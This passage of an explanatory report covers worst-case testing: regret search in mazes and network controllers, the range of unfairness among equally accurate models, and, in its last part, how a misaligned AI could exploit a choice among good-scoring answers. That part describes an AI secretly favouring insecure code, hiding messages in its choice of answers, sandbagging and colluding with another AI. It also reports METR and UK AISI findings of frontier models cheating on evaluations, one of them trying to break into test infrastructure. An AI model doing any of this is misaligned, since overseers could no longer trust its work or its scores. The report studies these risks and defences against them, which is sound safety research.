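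The method failed in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than training on random mazes when it relied on the agent's own record. With only three chests in an unusual maze, an agent rarely gets a high score by luck, so its record badly understates what is possible. ACCEL seems to have followed these misleading estimates further than prioritized level replay did, because its edits gave it more freedom. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese around a single maze, they found positions where even some of the more successful agents did badly.

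The edits in the main experiments could move walls but not the cheese, so ACCEL could only make more unusual mazes from ones it already had. In a further experiment, edits that could create unusual mazes kept the agent from learning the wrong goal even when the random program made none. A tester who uses ACCEL therefore has to check whether the permitted edits can change the feature that reveals the wrong goal, which is difficult when nobody knows what that goal is.

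The experiments also depended on the score being right in the unusual mazes. If the score had rewarded reaching an empty corner, the mouse would have had no regret there, and searching for regret could not have revealed the fault.

### Failures in network controllers

Hè and colleagues used regret to test three finished controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Sage sets how fast a computer sends data over a network, Pensieve chooses the picture quality of streamed video, and Park assigns jobs to servers. The researchers' program, ReGuard, leaves the controller unchanged and searches for conditions in which another controller would have done much better.

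A situation here is a sequence of conditions, such as the bandwidth available at each step. The operator first defines which sequences are feasible, for example by limiting data loss to 0.01%, capping the bandwidth or restricting how quickly it changes. ReGuard searches only within this set, called the feasible family.

The search is itself a reinforcement learning program. It observes the state of the network, sets the next condition, and receives a reward equal to the gap between the controller's score and a reference score. For Sage, the reference is the best score among three conventional methods, BBR, Cubic and NewReno. Each runs in its own copy of the network and faces the same conditions at the same moments, so one method's traffic can't affect another's. In one scenario with a fast link and occasional losses, Sage sent data 94% more slowly than BBR because it slowed down too sharply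 after each loss.

The reference controller may not be the best possible, so Hè and colleagues give a two-part argument relating the measured gap to the true one. Let R(x) be the exact regret in scenario x, measured against the best controller in a chosen class, and let A(x) be the approximate regret, measured against the reference. The reference belongs to the class, so it can't beat the best member, and A(x) is never larger than R(x). Let δ(x) be the most by which A(x) can fall below R(x).

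The second part concerns the search. Suppose it returns a scenario x′ whose approximate regret is within s of the highest in the feasible family. If w is the scenario with the highest exact regret, then:

R(x′) ≥ A(x′) ≥ A(w) − s ≥ R(w) − δ(w) − s

The returned scenario has a regret of at least 0.55 if the worst exact regret is 0.70, the reference falls short by at most 0.10 in that worst case, and the search falls short by at most 0.05.

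The first inequality is the most useful because it holds however poor the search is. If a reference has done better under the same conditions, the gap is real. The rest of the chain depends on s and δ, which are usually unknown, and Hè and colleagues don't claim that the search always meets its condition. A small gap could therefore mean that the controller is good, or that the search or the reference was weak. The result also depends on which methods are in the class. If it contains only BBR, Cubic and NewReno, picking the best of the three makes δ zero, but a fourth method might still have beaten them all.

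ReGuard found larger gaps than any of the methods Hè and colleagues compared it with. These are the mean gaps for two of the controllers:

| Controller | Ordinary conditions | Best competing search | ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 1.66% | 40.66% | 63.84% |
| Park | 0.29% | 7.05% | 43.49% |

For Pensieve, ReGuard's mean gap was about seven times that of the best competitor. Random sampling was the best competitor for both Pensieve and Sage, so even an undirected search can reveal a lot when failures are common. The comparison somewhat favours ReGuard, because it measures the gap that ReGuard tries to maximise.

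The scenarios were also useful for diagnosis. Park sent 5.6% of jobs to one slow server under normal workloads but 76.3% in the scenarios ReGuard found, even though at least one fast server was idle at 98.0% of the decisions. A tester who saw only the low score might have blamed the workload.

Hè and colleagues then compared the controllers' decisions with those of the references and derived simple rules that correct the controller in risky states. The first set of rules removed 79% to 85% of the gap in the scenarios ReGuard had found. After three rounds of searching and correcting, a new search found a mean gap of 3.8% for Sage, down from 63.8%. This is strong evidence that the rules fixed the faults ReGuard can find, but weaker evidence about faults it misses.

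### How much should the reference know?

A reference that knows more than the tested system can make unavoidable failures look like mistakes. Suppose a corridor in a maze forks, the exit is equally likely to be on either side, and a wrong turn lowers the score by 0.4. A reference that knows where the exit is always scores 1.0. An agent that can't see the exit and picks a side at random has an average regret of 0.2, and no other agent that can't see it can guarantee less on both versions of the maze. A search for high regret may keep returning to such forks even though the agent has nothing left to learn from them.

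Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that this weakens their guarantee. If 0.2 is the lowest worst-case regret any agent can achieve, training to reduce the worst case doesn't reward further improvement in other mazes once the agent's regret there is below 0.2, even if it could reach zero.

Pensieve's reference had an advantage of this kind because it chose the best sequence of picture qualities for the next few pieces of video using the actual bandwidth ReGuard had set for them. Pensieve had to choose each quality without that information, which may explain part of the gap between the two. The three references for Sage had no information about future conditions, but ReGuard picked the best of them after each run, and it had designed the conditions to make Sage in particular perform badly. Running the same search against BBR would show how large the gap is when a respected conventional method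 is the target.

The choice of reference also decides which crashes count against a self-driving car. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h and a cyclist appears from behind a van 20 metres ahead. If the reference is a driver who takes one second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 28 metres to stop. Braking alone can't prevent the crash, so the search discards it as unavoidable. If the reference reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes equally hard, it stops in about 17 metres, so the search reports the crash as a failure.

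Human reaction time is the right standard for testing whether the car is as safe as a competent driver. It is too lenient if the car's sensors and brakes could have prevented the crash, because the cyclist is hurt just as badly even if a human couldn't have stopped in time. Neither standard should assume knowledge of the cyclist behind the van before the car's sensors could detect them. However, a careful driver might have slowed down on seeing the van, so a tester who assumes the driver reacts only to visible cyclists would still excuse some crashes that good driving prevents.

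## How harmful can a trained model be while matching the best one's accuracy?

When the candidates are trained models, researchers call the good region the Rashomon set. It contains every model of a chosen type whose error is at most ε above the lowest error that type can reach. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which several people give credible but conflicting accounts of the same crime.

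In most of this research, the harm is unequal treatment of two groups, as when a loan model rejects women more often than men. Researchers usually look for the fairest of the models that match the best one's accuracy, because US anti-discrimination law can hold a company liable if a less discriminatory method would have served it equally well. A tester can use the same searches to find the least fair model by reversing the goal.

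### Why many models fit equally well

Data rarely determine one best model. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) give several reasons in *Allocation Multiplicity*: outcomes may be partly random, the data may contain too little information to identify the real pattern, and training involves random choices. If two loan applicants have identical files and only one repays, any model that treats them alike is wrong about one of them. Across thousands of such cases, two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people.

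The number of mistakes limits how far two models can differ. If the only answers are yes and no, two models disagree about a person only when exactly one of them is wrong. So if the best model misclassifies 10% of people and another misclassifies 10% + ε, they disagree on at most 20% + ε. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, cite this limit from earlier work and point out that when the best model misclassifies 25% of people, an equally accurate one can disagree with it on up to half of them. If the best model makes no mistakes, the limit is ε. Hard, noisy problems such as predicting crime or debt therefore leave the most room for a harmful model that matches the best one's accuracy.

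### Ten loan applicants

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, work out what each changed decision costs in accuracy. Suppose a bank has N applicants and applicant i has a probability p_i of repaying. The most accurate rule accepts everyone whose probability is above 0.5. If the bank reverses its decision on applicant i, the expected error rises by:

|2p_i − 1| / N

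Reversing the decision for an applicant with p = 0.5 doesn't change expected accuracy, because either decision is equally likely to be right. A model stays in the Rashomon set as long as the sum of |2p_i − 1| over its reversed decisions is at most Nε.

Take ten applicants in two groups of five:

| Group | Probabilities of repaying | Accepted by the most accurate rule |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.90, 0.20 | 4 of 5 |
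| Second | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.10 | 4 of 5 |

With ε = 0.05, the model can make up to 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 fewer correct decisions in expectation. Rejecting the three borderline applicants in the first group reduces the expected number by 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.50, exactly the limit. The first group's acceptance rate falls from 80% to 20%, while the second group's stays at 80%. A five-point drop in expected accuracy, from 78.5% to 73.5%, therefore allows a 60-point gap in acceptance rates between the groups.

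*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) distinguishes three ways to explore a Rashomon set: listing all its members, sampling some of them, and searching for a member with a particular property. All three are easy with ten applicants.

Ten yes-or-no decisions allow 1,024 possible models. Only eight stay within the budget, because reversing the decision on anyone except the three borderline applicants uses at least 0.60, which is more than the budget allows. A tester who lists all eight finds one with no gap between the groups, three with a gap of 20 points, three with 40 and one with 60. A tester who picks one of the eight at random gets an average gap of 30 points and has a one-in-eight chance of picking the worst. A direct search reaches the 60-point gap immediately by rejecting accepted applicants in the first group, starting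 with those whose rejection uses the least of the budget, until the budget runs out.

The methods differ much more when there are more people. Suppose the bank has ten copies of each applicant, 100 in all, with the same tolerance. The budget is now 5, enough to reject any combination of the thirty borderline applicants, so the set has more than a billion members. Only one has the 60-point gap, and a random draw has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it. Listing every member is still possible for some simple types of model, such as small decision trees, but not for most others. A direct search is still fast for this kind of gap because it takes little more than sorting people by how much accuracy is lost when their decision changes. For other measures, finding the most extreme model can be very hard.

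In this example, a model is any list of decisions, whether or not a training method could produce it. Dai and colleagues call the resulting set the largest possible Rashomon set. Its worst member is therefore an upper limit on harm, which a bank restricted to one type of model may not reach.

### How wide the range is in real data

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) presents a method that later work on fairness ranges builds on. The method retrains a model repeatedly, penalizing it for exceeding the error limit, until it finds the smallest or largest gap between two groups that the limit allows. The researchers applied it to COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, using records from Broward County, Florida.

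The candidates were logistic regressions, a simple kind of statistical model, based only on a defendant's age and number of earlier offences. A candidate counted as good if its loss (a measure of error) on the training data was within 1% of that of COMPAS. The figures below are average predicted risk for Black defendants minus average predicted risk for white defendants, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Defendants compared | Smallest gap | Largest gap | COMPAS |
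|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

Among all defendants, the racial gap in scores varies by 18 points across similarly accurate models, from slightly lower scores for Black defendants to clearly higher ones. Coston and colleagues conclude that accuracy can't justify the gap in COMPAS, because other models perform as well with a smaller gap.

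The last column also shows that a search for the worst case can miss larger gaps. COMPAS has a larger gap than the supposed maximum of 0.120, which is possible because it uses up to 137 features and may not belong to the class of models that Coston and colleagues searched. A tester who relied on that maximum would have underestimated the gap of a system already in use, because the maximum over one class of models is a poor guide to how large the gap can be in a richer class.

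Langlade and colleagues made the search exact. Earlier methods replaced the count of mistakes with a smoother measure that is easier to optimise, which tends to make the Rashomon set look smaller than it is. Langlade and colleagues count mistakes directly and write the problem as equations and limits. A solver then finds the most extreme member of the Rashomon set and proves that no other member is more extreme, without listing every member.

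They tried this on two types of model. A scoring system adds up points for a person's features and compares the total with a threshold, while a decision diagram is a flowchart whose branches can rejoin. One of the datasets covered credit card customers in Taiwan, and the models predicted who would fail to pay. The figures are the share of men predicted to default minus the share of women, averaged over five training samples of 500 people:

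| Tolerance | Scoring systems | Decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.160 to 0.059 | −0.279 to 0.193 |
| 20% | −0.236 to 0.137 | −0.330 to 0.244 |

At the 1% tolerance, the scoring system that is worst for women predicts default for them 16 percentage points more often than for men. The type of model matters more than the tolerance, since decision diagrams have a wider range at 1% than scoring systems have at 20%.

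These tolerances are smaller than they look because they are percentages of the gap between the best model's error and the error from giving everyone the more common answer. If those errors were 14% and 22%, a tolerance of 1% would allow 0.08 percentage points of extra error. That is less than one extra mistake in a sample of 500 people, so only models that made exactly as many mistakes as the best one would qualify. Much of the range can therefore come from models tied for best, as it did in the electricity network, where different plans had the same lowest cost.

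Even exact answers can vary a lot from sample to sample. When Langlade and colleagues limited scoring systems to nine non-zero weights, the average range at a 5% tolerance was −0.098 to −0.017, so on average even the most favourable models predicted default more often for women. They describe this kind of result as certifiably inevitable, but the upper figure had a standard deviation of 0.110 across the five samples, more than six times its distance from zero. The solver's proof applies to each sample of 500 and doesn't show that the same bias is inevitable among all customers.

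### Typical members and extreme ones

A lender that wanted to avoid a particular group or a developer who planted a hidden trigger in a model would be in the contractor's position. The extremes set limits on what any of them could do, but they don't predict what ordinary training will produce.

Dai and colleagues show why a random member is rarely extreme. For a large dataset, they prove that the probability of a random member reversing the decision on a person is about:

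1 / (1 + e^(Cw))

Here w is |2p − 1| for that person, and C depends on the data and the tolerance. The probability of a reversal is close to a half for borderline people and falls as the outcome becomes more certain. The formula does not depend on which group a person belongs to, and one person's reversal is almost independent of another's. Random reversals therefore affect both groups and partly offset each other, whereas all of the most extreme member's reversals widen the gap.

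They compared direct search with random sampling on three standard datasets, looking for the fairest model. Direct search eliminated the gap in acceptance rates while lowering accuracy by less than half a point in two datasets and slightly more than two points in the third. Randomly sampled models did not come close to eliminating the gap, even though they changed many decisions. With an accuracy tolerance of two points, the average sampled model reversed 12% of decisions in a German credit dataset, 7% in a census dataset and 5% in a health dataset.

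Someone could also train many models and keep the one that suits them best, which falls between drawing one at random and searching directly. In the German credit data, the fairest 2.5% of random members had a gap at least 46% smaller than the most accurate model's. Drawing 40 members would give a 64% chance (1 − 0.975^40) of getting at least one of these. In the health data, drawing from all possible members helped little, but drawing only from linear models worked better. What counts as typical therefore depends on how the models are produced. These results are about finding fairer members, and the distance from a typical member to the least fair one could be quite different.

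Singh and Castillo studied how much similarly accurate models disagree in practice. They assembled records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 from prisons in Catalonia, which have used a risk score called RisCanvi since 2009. They trained scoring systems to predict who would return to prison for a new crime within five years, then searched within a tolerance of 0.01 for models with similar error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. Ten runs produced 78 models.

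Two of these models, picked at random, gave the same prediction for a randomly chosen person 91% of the time. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of the people in the test set. The models used quite different weights, but they mostly made mistakes on the same people and disagreed mainly about people close to the cutoff.

The theoretical minimum agreement is far lower. Singh and Castillo prove that models agree least when their mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over everyone. For 78 models that are each wrong 35% of the time, roughly the test-set error rate of Singh and Castillo's ordinary scoring systems, the minimum is about 54%.

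However, the 78 models are neither a random sample of the Rashomon set nor its extremes. The search kept only models with small differences between groups, and every model had to raise a person's risk score when a risk factor got worse. Singh and Castillo suggest that these requirements may have made the models more alike. The solver also ran out of time before proving that it had found the best models. The 91% is therefore weak evidence about a developer who wants to do harm, though it is good evidence about developers who choose carefully.

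Even this modest disagreement gives some power to anyone who can pick a different model for each person. Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. Compared with the ordinary scoring systems, this lowered the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. They chose the rule to protect inmates, but an institution could harm inmates by always taking the highest score instead.

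Jain and colleagues compared sampled models with the full range of outcomes possible at the same level of success. They simulated a hospital that could offer a care programme to only some of 1,000 patients, and measured success as the share of places given to patients who would have enough chronic illnesses the following year. They produced models in four ways, including training on different subsets of the data and perturbing a neural network's weights, and kept those with nearly the lowest loss. In one setting, perturbing the weights gave 999 models that selected only 54 different sets of patients.

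Two selections from the sampled models agreed on whether to select a given patient about 95% of the time, compared with about 75% among all equally successful selections. Jain and colleagues also compared the illness of the selected Black and white patients using a ratio, with values above 1 meaning that the Black patients were sicker. The lowest ratio from any sampled model was about 1.2, but an equally successful selection could have had a ratio of about 0.9.

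Part of this difference comes from hindsight. The full range includes selections that a hospital could identify only if it knew in advance who would fall ill. The comparison shows that sampling misses much of the full range, but it probably overstates how much of the rest a hospital could reach in practice.

### Whether the extremes hold for other people

A search for the most extreme model can pick up chance patterns in the data, just as a noisy test can pass candidates who were lucky. If three women in a sample happen to have unusual records, the search may find a model that singles them out, and its gap may shrink when the model is applied to new customers.

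Coston and colleagues guarded against this by finding the extremes on one half of the COMPAS data and measuring the figures in their table on the other, so the range isn't merely a product of the sample used for the search. They also derive a limit on the error, which shrinks as the number of people in each group grows. Even under the best conditions their theory covers, halving a group's part of this limit takes four times as many people in that group, so the size of the smaller group usually determines how far a tester can trust the result.

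A random split only tests whether a result holds for more people of the same kind. Singh and Castillo trained scoring systems on data about people released up to 2018 and tested them on people released in 2019. For systems trained only for accuracy, the largest gap between groups in false alarm rates was 30.1 points in training and 2.5 in the test. This drop may not be due to chance in the training sample, because the two sets differed in make-up. For releases from 2015 to 2018, the training data included only people who had reoffended. Gaps can also grow. Jain and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model chosen for being less discriminatory can become more discriminatory in a new population.

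The available data may not cover the people who matter most. A bank learns whether somebody repays only if it lends to them. Coston and colleagues simulated this with 7,414 loan applications to an Australian bank, which had funded 44.9% of them. The measured gap between richer and poorer regions was smaller among funded applicants than among all applicants. A tester who searched for the worst model using only the funded applicants would have underestimated its harm, even with a perfect solver.

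The exact searches also cover only small models, with a few dozen features at most. For neural networks, testers can perturb the weights or retrain from different starting points, but these methods can miss a more harmful network that also meets the accuracy requirement. The greatest harm they find is therefore a lower bound on the constrained worst case, which could be much higher.

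## What harm can an AI choose among answers that all score well?

A misaligned AI that can choose among many correct answers may keep choosing the ones that also serve another aim. Pfau and Irving call this the exploitable search problem in *Unexploitable search* (2025). A lender who picks the least fair of many equally accurate models chooses once, whereas the AI chooses again with every reply and can fit its choice to the request.

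In the main example, a team asks an AI which experiments to run first. The AI gives sound advice every time but never mentions a mistake that the team has overlooked.

A commenter on the post objected that this is sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than one could, because an answer that pointed out the mistake would be better and a judge able to recognise the mistake would prefer it. The commenter's central case was a harmful answer that does well on everything anyone can check, such as working code with a security hole. Pfau and Irving replied that the advice example still counts if judges can't recognise the problem. This may happen because a convincing explanation is too hard to find, or because the harm builds up over many steps that nobody reviews together.

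### A secret reward or a hidden message

Let q be a request, A(q) the AI's answer to it, and P(q, y) the score of any answer y, from 0 to 1. The AI performs well if its average score is within ε of the average for a near-optimal AI, A*:

average of P(q, A(q)) ≥ average of P(q, A*(q)) − ε

The candidate here is the AI's whole way of answering, so the standard applies to its average score rather than to each reply. With an ε of 0.01, an AI could answer 99 requests perfectly, give a worthless answer to the hundredth, and still count as good.

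Pfau and Irving describe two aims that a misaligned AI might pursue within this limit. One is to maximise a secret reward S(q, y), such as how easily a particular attacker could break into program y, while keeping its average score high. This is the constrained search from the start of the report with S in place of D, except that the overseers don't know what S is.

The other aim is to send a hidden message through the choice of answer. Suppose a request has 1,024 equally good answers, and the AI and the recipient number them in the same way. Each choice then conveys log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A hundred such replies carry 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of ordinary text, and thirteen are enough for a 128-bit encryption key. The recipient could be a later copy of the same AI that reads the code.

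Ruling out answers reduces this capacity slowly. If the overseers excluded 99% of the answers, about ten would remain, and each reply could still carry more than three bits. The capacity reaches zero only when one answer remains or when the choice doesn't depend on the message, for example when somebody picks the answer by rolling dice.

Pfau and Irving care mostly about the secret reward, but a condition on hidden messages is easier to state because it doesn't mention S. They argue that, roughly, an AI that can't send much information through its choices will also struggle to pursue a secret reward. But the connection is loose. An AI that puts the same flaw in every program sends no message, because its answers never vary, yet the flaw still does its full harm.

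### How many working programs are insecure?

A tester can measure code's performance with ordinary tests and its harm with security tests. *DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written code, argues for running both on the same program. Separate averages don't show how many working programs are insecure. If 80% of programs work and 60% are secure, anywhere from 40% to 60% could be both, so anywhere from 25% to 50% of the working programs could be insecure.

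Researchers tested web applications that language models had written in 2025 for both correctness and security. On average across models, their attacks succeeded against more than half of the applications that worked correctly. The true share of insecure applications may be higher, because a failed attack doesn't prove that an application is secure.

Newer models still have this problem. *RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between working code and secure code in tasks from real software projects. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a comparison of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models over 200 tasks. These models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but they still produced working code far more often than secure code. The security company Checkmarx, which has an interest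 in such a result, paid for the comparison but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

Better coding can increase the share of programs that pass their tests but are insecure, even if the share of working programs that are insecure stays the same. Suppose half of all working programs are insecure. If 50% of programs work, 25% of all programs are insecure and pass their tests. If 90% work, the figure is 45%.

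These shares reflect something close to random selection, since there is no sign that the models chose the flaws on purpose. An AI that did choose them on purpose could do far more harm. If only 5% of working programs were insecure and the AI considered a hundred of them before answering, the chance of finding at least one insecure program would be 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. It could also look for a flaw that the usual security tests miss.

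There is little evidence so far that deployed models choose harmful answers from among those that score well. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage research and confirmed no instances. Its scenarios were realistic enough that the models couldn't reliably tell them from real use. This is good evidence against frequent, visible sabotage, but sabotage that looks like an honest mistake is the hardest kind to confirm.

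### High scores that come from cheating

A program with a security hole has at least done what the programmer's tests measure. Sometimes the score itself is false. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier AI models, had this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The result depended mostly on what METR did with attempts to cheat:

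| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

The model did the same work in every row, and only the definition of good performance changed. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three figures robust. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

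METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. According to NIST, the US standards agency, other models have looked up benchmark answers online and found later versions of a program in its project's history.

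Most high-scoring runs on a hard task can be cheats even when cheating is rare overall. If a model solves a task honestly in 1% of its runs and cheats successfully in 5%, five out of every six passing runs are cheats. That may be why METR had no data for several of its longest and most informative tasks once it excluded the cheating attempts.

Counting cheats as failures gives a better estimate of what the model can do without cheating. But a customer whose tests have similar bugs would accept the cheats, so for that customer they belong among the answers that score well.

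UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) found that the behaviour isn't peculiar to one model. Its tests ask a model to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated computer system, with rules about what the model may attack. An automated monitor then looked for runs in which the model broke the rules or went outside the task. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, and none had instructions to do so. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives these rates:

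| Model | Share of runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The monitor may have missed some attempts, so the true rates may be higher. The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 475 runs and has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so small differences between models may be due to chance. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and thinks the details of training matter more. It doesn't assume the models meant to deceive anyone. When AISI questioned them afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

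In AISI's most striking case, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure, but did no damage. A search for high regret would have discarded this task along with the unsolvable mazes, because no legitimate solution existed. A tester who wants to know what a model does when it can't succeed honestly therefore has to include some impossible tasks on purpose.

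### A game that punishes predictable choices

Suppose that the scores are honest but nobody can tell which of the good answers are harmful. Overseers could still try to stop the AI from favouring any of them. Pfau and Irving propose training it on a zero-sum game, in which one player's win is the other's loss. Alice is the AI in training and Bob is a second AI. Each round has four steps:

1. Bob sees a request and picks a classifier, which is a rule that marks some possible answers as "evil". He doesn't show it to Alice.
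2. Alice answers the request.
3. If the classifier doesn't mark her answer, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob has to produce an unmarked answer that scores about as well. He wins if he can.

The word "evil" is misleading, because Bob may mark any answers he likes, harmful or not. Step 4 stops him from marking all of them.

Suppose a request has four equally good answers, a, b, c and d. Bob should mark three of them, since he needs only one unmarked answer for himself. If Alice only ever answers a or b, Bob can leave c unmarked and win every round. Her best strategy is to give each answer with probability 1/4, so that she has a one-in-four chance of choosing the unmarked one. Bob has to leave each answer unmarked equally often, or Alice would choose the one he leaves unmarked most often.

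If Alice chooses at random among n good answers, she wins one round in n on average. Pfau and Irving sketch a proof that this is the only equilibrium if both players have unlimited computing power and every answer either succeeds or fails. When Alice plays this way, she can't send a hidden message, because her choice depends only on chance. She also can't get more of a secret reward than a random good answer would give her. But the incentive to learn this strategy is weak when n is large. With 1,024 good answers, even a perfect Alice wins only about 0.1% of rounds, compared with none for a predictable Alice.

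### Are half of the answers good?

Choosing at random prevents Alice from favouring harmful answers, but it doesn't remove them. Pfau and Irving therefore start with the weak goal of keeping the probability of a bad answer to at most one half. To reach it, they assume that near every bad answer there is a good answer with a similar score, which they call the symmetric solutions assumption. This would be true if every bad program were a good program plus a subtle flaw that could be removed without lowering the score much. If each bad answer can be paired with a different good answer, there are at least as many good answers as bad ones, and a uniform choice is good at least half the time.

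As worded, however, the assumption allows many bad answers to share one good neighbour. A clean program with three places where a flaw could go has eight versions, seven of which contain at least one flaw. Cutting the flaws out of any of the seven gives the same clean program, so every bad version has a good neighbour. But a uniform choice returns the clean program only one time in eight. Pfau and Irving say a fuller analysis would have to define "near". For the result to hold, that definition has to exclude cases like this.

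### Why not reward randomness directly?

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. It is 10 bits for a choice among 1,024 equally likely answers and zero when the answer never changes. Developers can add an entropy bonus to the reward, or use GFlowNets, a family of methods that train a model to give each answer with a probability proportional to its reward. The choice of answers by a perfectly trained GFlowNet could not carry a hidden message.

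Pfau and Irving expect such perfect training to be infeasible in most cases, and an imperfectly trained model can earn the bonus without becoming safer. For example, a program with ten variables, each with two possible names, has 1,024 versions. An AI that chooses the names at random can put the same security hole in every version and still earn 10 bits of entropy.

Another idea comes from theoretical computer science. A hash function turns any text into a number that looks random. The overseers could pick a random hash function with a k-bit output and accept only answers whose hash is zero. About one answer in 2^k would pass, so a k of 10 would leave about one of the 1,024 good answers. They could raise k until scores began to fall, which would also let them estimate roughly how many good answers there were.

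This fails whether k is small or large. If k is small, the AI can keep its flawed program and reword the comments until the hash comes out right, which takes about 1,024 attempts when k is 10. UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* raises this problem and says that a useful restriction would have to apply to the key elements of a solution, not its wording. If k is large, nobody has an efficient way to find an answer that passes. Pfau and Irving think k might have to be in the thousands, because an AI could hide its choices in the spacing, comments and names of hundreds of lines of code. AISI adds that a model might underperform on purpose to make the overseers stop tightening the restriction too early.

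The game has a related weakness, since its equilibrium is the same as the optimum for entropy if the players have no limits. Pfau and Irving hope it will do better when the players have limits. Bob's classifiers could be short prompts. An answer would count as marked if a language model assigned it a lower probability with the prompt than without it. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Bob would ignore such renamings and focus on features that someone can describe in a few words.

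There are 2^1,000 possible solutions of 1,000 bits, but only 1,024 prompts of 10 bits. If prompts about that short could describe every property that matters for safety, training might converge exponentially faster than with an entropy bonus on the solution's text. But this is only a hope, and such prompts would not cover a flaw that takes a page to explain. The method also relies on Bob doing his best. If Alice and Bob share a misaligned aim, they could collude by never trying the answers that training would otherwise reinforce.

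### Would the game reward harm?

The commenter who raised sandbagging also thought the game might make a harmless AI worse. Suppose Bob has only two classifiers, one that marks harmful answers and one that marks harmless ones. If Alice always gives harmless answers, Bob picks the classifier that marks harmless ones, produces a harmful answer with the same score, and wins. Alice therefore does best by giving harmful answers half the time. The commenter saw no way to get from that strategy to an AI that almost never does harm.

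Pfau and Irving replied that Alice should do harm only as often as harm occurs among good answers. If 1% of the good answers are harmful, choosing uniformly among them produces a harmful one 1% of the time, so an AI that is always harmless is close to equilibrium. The commenter answered that this relies on Bob being able to single out any answer, which the short prompts were supposed to replace.

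In a longer reply, Pfau and Irving argued that most short prompts, such as one requiring a research plan to draw on a particular paper, have nothing to do with safety. If Alice is harmless, Bob would gain most from features she rarely produces, most of which would be irrelevant to harm. If she has a secret aim, Bob would not mark the answers that don't serve it, so she would have to spread her answers over many aims. Pfau and Irving also expect an answer that serves many harmful aims at once to be visibly bad and lose reward.

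In the same reply, Pfau and Irving distinguish three levels of safety. The least demanding is that Alice's answers cover nearly all reasonable approaches to a task. The next is that her harmful answers don't keep serving the same aim. The most demanding is that harmful answers are rare overall. Pfau and Irving doubt that the game can achieve this for hidden flaws in code, and they largely accept the objection on that point.

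The middle level would still be useful against attacks that need several flaws to match. Suppose a break-in needs matching flaws in five separate programs, and there are ten possible designs for the flaw. An AI that chooses freely can match them every time. If the game forces it to pick a design at random for each program, all five match in one case out of 10,000. This would not help against an attacker who needs only one flaw.

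The commenter preferred to keep the AI close to what a person would do. A human takes over partway through an answer and finishes it as well and as safely as possible. A second model learns to imitate these continuations, and training penalises the AI for departing from them. The penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the AI always leaves a certain flaw that only 1% of human programmers would leave, that choice adds log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.6 bits, to the penalty, compared with one bit if half of them would leave it.

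Unlike the game, this method directly discourages behaviour that looks odd for a human, but it gives much less protection against mistakes that people often make. Pfau and Irving objected that it needs a continuing supply of human work and keeps the AI near human ability, neither of which is acceptable for AI research at the level they have in mind. They acknowledged that the method might be preferable if capable humans were cheap to consult.

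Nobody appears to have published an experiment on the game itself. Pfau and Irving described one that would persuade them, in which a model is trained to imitate code with security holes and then trained on the game. The test is whether the holes become as rare as they were originally without too much training. UK AISI says it knows of no prior work on a benchmark for exploitable search, or on trials of entropy bonuses, KL penalties and diversity games.

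The closest results come from a different problem, finding loopholes in regulations. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), researchers trained models to find these loopholes and patched ones that the models found. Entropy bonuses and KL penalties only slightly changed what the models found. The training rewarded finding loopholes, so both methods were working against the reward. In exploitable search, harmful and harmless answers earn the same reward, so weaker pressure might be enough to change which answers a model finds.

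### Can language models choose at random?

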